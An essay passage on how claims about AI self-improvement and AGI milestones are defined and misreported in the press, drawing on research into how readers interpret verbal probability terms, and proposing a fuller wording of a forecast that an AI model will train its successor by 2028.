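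Journalists mostly reported the human help but changed the claim in other ways. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, shortened the definition by leaving out the tasks that take a few days. His article also opened by saying that agents produced over three days of "research output" for every day that human researchers worked. OpenAI's figure was 3.1 agent-workdays of *effort*, which it calculated from how long the agents ran. Three agents that each ran for eight hours and achieved nothing would count as three agent-workdays. Kahn quoted the figure correctly later in the article. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) explained that the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

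Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) gave the full definition and reported the interventions. But people who saw only the headline would probably have thought of an AI improving itself rather than one doing assigned tasks. OpenAI encouraged this interpretation by describing the data as evidence of progress towards "RSI". Willison (2026) noticed that OpenAI never spelled out the term.

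### Has it arrived?

In November 2026, METR published a study, commissioned by Anthropic, of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on "well-specified tasks" about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*, a Romanian news report, gives the figure as 1.9 times and adds METR's estimate that AI could account for about 80% of the acceleration.

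That 80% is a share of the acceleration, but someone who heard that "AI is responsible for 80%" might think AI does four-fifths of the research. If the old rate of progress was 1 and the new one is 1.9, the acceleration is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72. AI would then account for 0.72 of the present 1.9, or about 38% of the current rate. METR called the estimate uncertain and warned that AI could not yet make very large, fully autonomous contributions to the main stages of training a model. Clark's milestone therefore had not been reached, even if all the study's findings were correct.

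Some critics doubted the number too. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic had redacted the evidence METR found most useful, shortly before selling shares to the public. Others attributed the improvement to Anthropic's rapidly growing spending on computing, though METR was confident that a faster increase in training compute did not explain it. *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI, argues that people were confusing "weak recursion", in which a technology is an important input into its own production, with AI that controls the development of its successors. METR's study was about weak recursion, but some of the reaction to it was about losing control of AI.

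Later that month OpenAI gave its new model, GPT-6.2 Astra, a "High" rating for AI self-improvement (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier*, 2026). thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the company as saying this was the first model it had released externally to meet the "High threshold". In the 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, that threshold meant roughly that a model helped each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineering assistant would. Fully automated research belonged to the next tier, "Critical". Few readers would guess from the words "High" and "self-improvement" that the rating compared the model to an engineering assistant.

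People also disagreed about whether AGI had arrived, often without defining it. In September, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said of AGI, "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, declared that it had arrived. AGI Society found that neither had specified a definition or a test. Marcus replied to Huang with criteria that he and Miles Brundage had published earlier, which require an AI to complete at least eight of ten very different tasks. Readers who object to the tasks can still see what Marcus would accept as AGI.

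In November, after an Anthropic researcher announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous math problem, with Claude's help, Elon Musk wrote that superintelligence had undeniably arrived. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that he didn't name the model. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that there was still no car that could drive itself everywhere and no robot that could match an eight-year-old, in an exchange quoted in NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). Both men could be right about the facts they cited, because Musk was thinking of the hardest thing AI had done and LeCun of easy things it still couldn't do.

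One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* shows how a short definition can make a verdict about AGI more useful, even to readers who prefer a stricter definition. Its author, an entrepreneurship professor, defined AGI before judging a new Claude model. He took it to mean AI "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that people can do with a computer, and pointed out that this excludes physical work, dealing with other people and most actual jobs. He concluded that the model was "almost" AGI. It had produced a plausible business plan and a research paper close to a real contribution, but the paper ran to 182 pages because the model never cut anything. If AGI meant running a business independently, he thought, it had probably not arrived.

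### Do clearer statements help?

Nobody seems to have tested whether definitions of AI milestones help readers, but psychologists have tested definitions of probability words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate science for governments, defines "very likely" as a probability of at least 90%, for instance, and "unlikely" as no more than 33%.

In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) gave people sentences from IPCC reports and asked what probabilities terms such as "very likely" conveyed. The answers were often far from the official meanings and tended towards the middle of the scale. Typical answers for "very likely" were nearer 70% than 90%. Giving people the IPCC's table of meanings did not solve the problem, but printing the numerical range beside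 the term in the sentence worked better.

Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, repeated the test with 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. Across the samples, people took the words to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Adding the numerical range brought their answers closer to the official meanings, helped them tell the terms apart, and made interpretations in different languages more alike. Many answers still fell outside the printed range, so some readers apparently kept their own definitions.

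American intelligence agencies have a similar list in Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for their analysts. It does for the whole intelligence community what Sherman Kent wanted in the 1950s, but its meanings differ from the IPCC's:

| Term | IPCC | Directive 203 |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not, or roughly even chance | 33–66% | 45–55% |
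| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |

Clark's 60% would be "likely" in an intelligence report, but in a climate report it would be too low for "likely" and could be "about as likely as not". A writer who uses one of these words without giving its range can't rely on an official meaning, because there are at least two.

The directive also tells analysts not to put a likelihood and their confidence in the judgement in the same sentence. "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" makes the reader track two kinds of uncertainty at once. AI forecasters could follow the same rule by stating a probability, such as 60%, in one sentence and how much evidence supports it in the next.

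Wintle and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities: Very likely to be somewhat more confusing than numbers*, tested the directive's terms on 924 people online. Some saw the numerical range in brackets after each term, some could see the range by hovering over the term, some could click to open the full table, and a control group got no help. Only the brackets made a substantial difference. With them, 66% of interpretations matched the directive on average, compared with 32% in the control group.

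Wintle's study is the best available evidence on where to put a definition. *AI 2027* explained its date in a footnote, which readers had to open, much as Wintle's participants had to click to see a range. If AI definitions work like probability ranges, forecasters should put them in the sentence itself. But a range is only two numbers, while a definition of automated AI research may need a paragraph, and nobody knows how much of it people would read. Even with the ranges in brackets, a third of interpretations were wrong, so it may be safer to avoid a familiar word like "AGI" than to define it, since readers may keep the meaning they already had in mind.

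### Clark's forecast, rewritten

A fuller version of Clark's forecast could look like this, with italics for everything that he would have to add:

> Jack Clark gives about a 60% chance that, by the end of 2028, a frontier AI model will be able to train a better successor without human involvement. *The model must do everything from the first design to the final checks, though people may approve the budget.* Models behind the frontier don't count, *and neither does fine-tuning an existing model. The 60% already allows for the chance that governments halt such training. Three outside auditors will decide by majority before April 2029. They may rely on a real training run or, if no company has allowed one, on a smaller trial in which the model did every step.*

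| Part | What Clark supplied | What he would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A frontier model able to train its successor autonomously; "better" comes from his Axios interview | Which steps the model must do, and whether people may approve the budget |
| Exclusions | Models behind the frontier, which he expected sooner | Fine-tuning |
| Deadline | The end of 2028 | Nothing |
| Probability | About 60% | Confirmation that it still applies |
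| Condition | None | Whether the number allows for a government halt |
| Test | None | Who decides, when and on what evidence |

Clark might reject some of these additions. He could insist that "no-human-involved" rules out even approving a budget, in which case the supervised builder would no longer count. It also matters whether his 60% assumes no government halt. Suppose he puts the chance of a halt at 20% and thinks a halt would rule out the milestone. If his 60% already allows for that, his probability without a halt is 75%. If he was assuming no halt, his overall probability is 48%.

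The smaller trial is the weakest part of the test. Clark expected frontier models to be harder to train than small ones, so the auditors would have to judge whether success in the trial was good enough. Without the trial, however, the forecast would fail if a capable model existed but its owner never let it try, even though Clark was forecasting what a model could do. He has never given a probability for this exact event, so he would need to read the whole paragraph before repeating his 60%.

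The paragraph is too long for a headline, but most of what Clark supplied fits into one sentence: "Anthropic co-founder sees 60% chance that by end of 2028 a leading AI model will be able to train its successor without human help." This version avoids "recursive self-improvement", keeps the words "end of" and "able to", and makes clear whose belief it is. A news site could use it as the headline and print the paragraph underneath.
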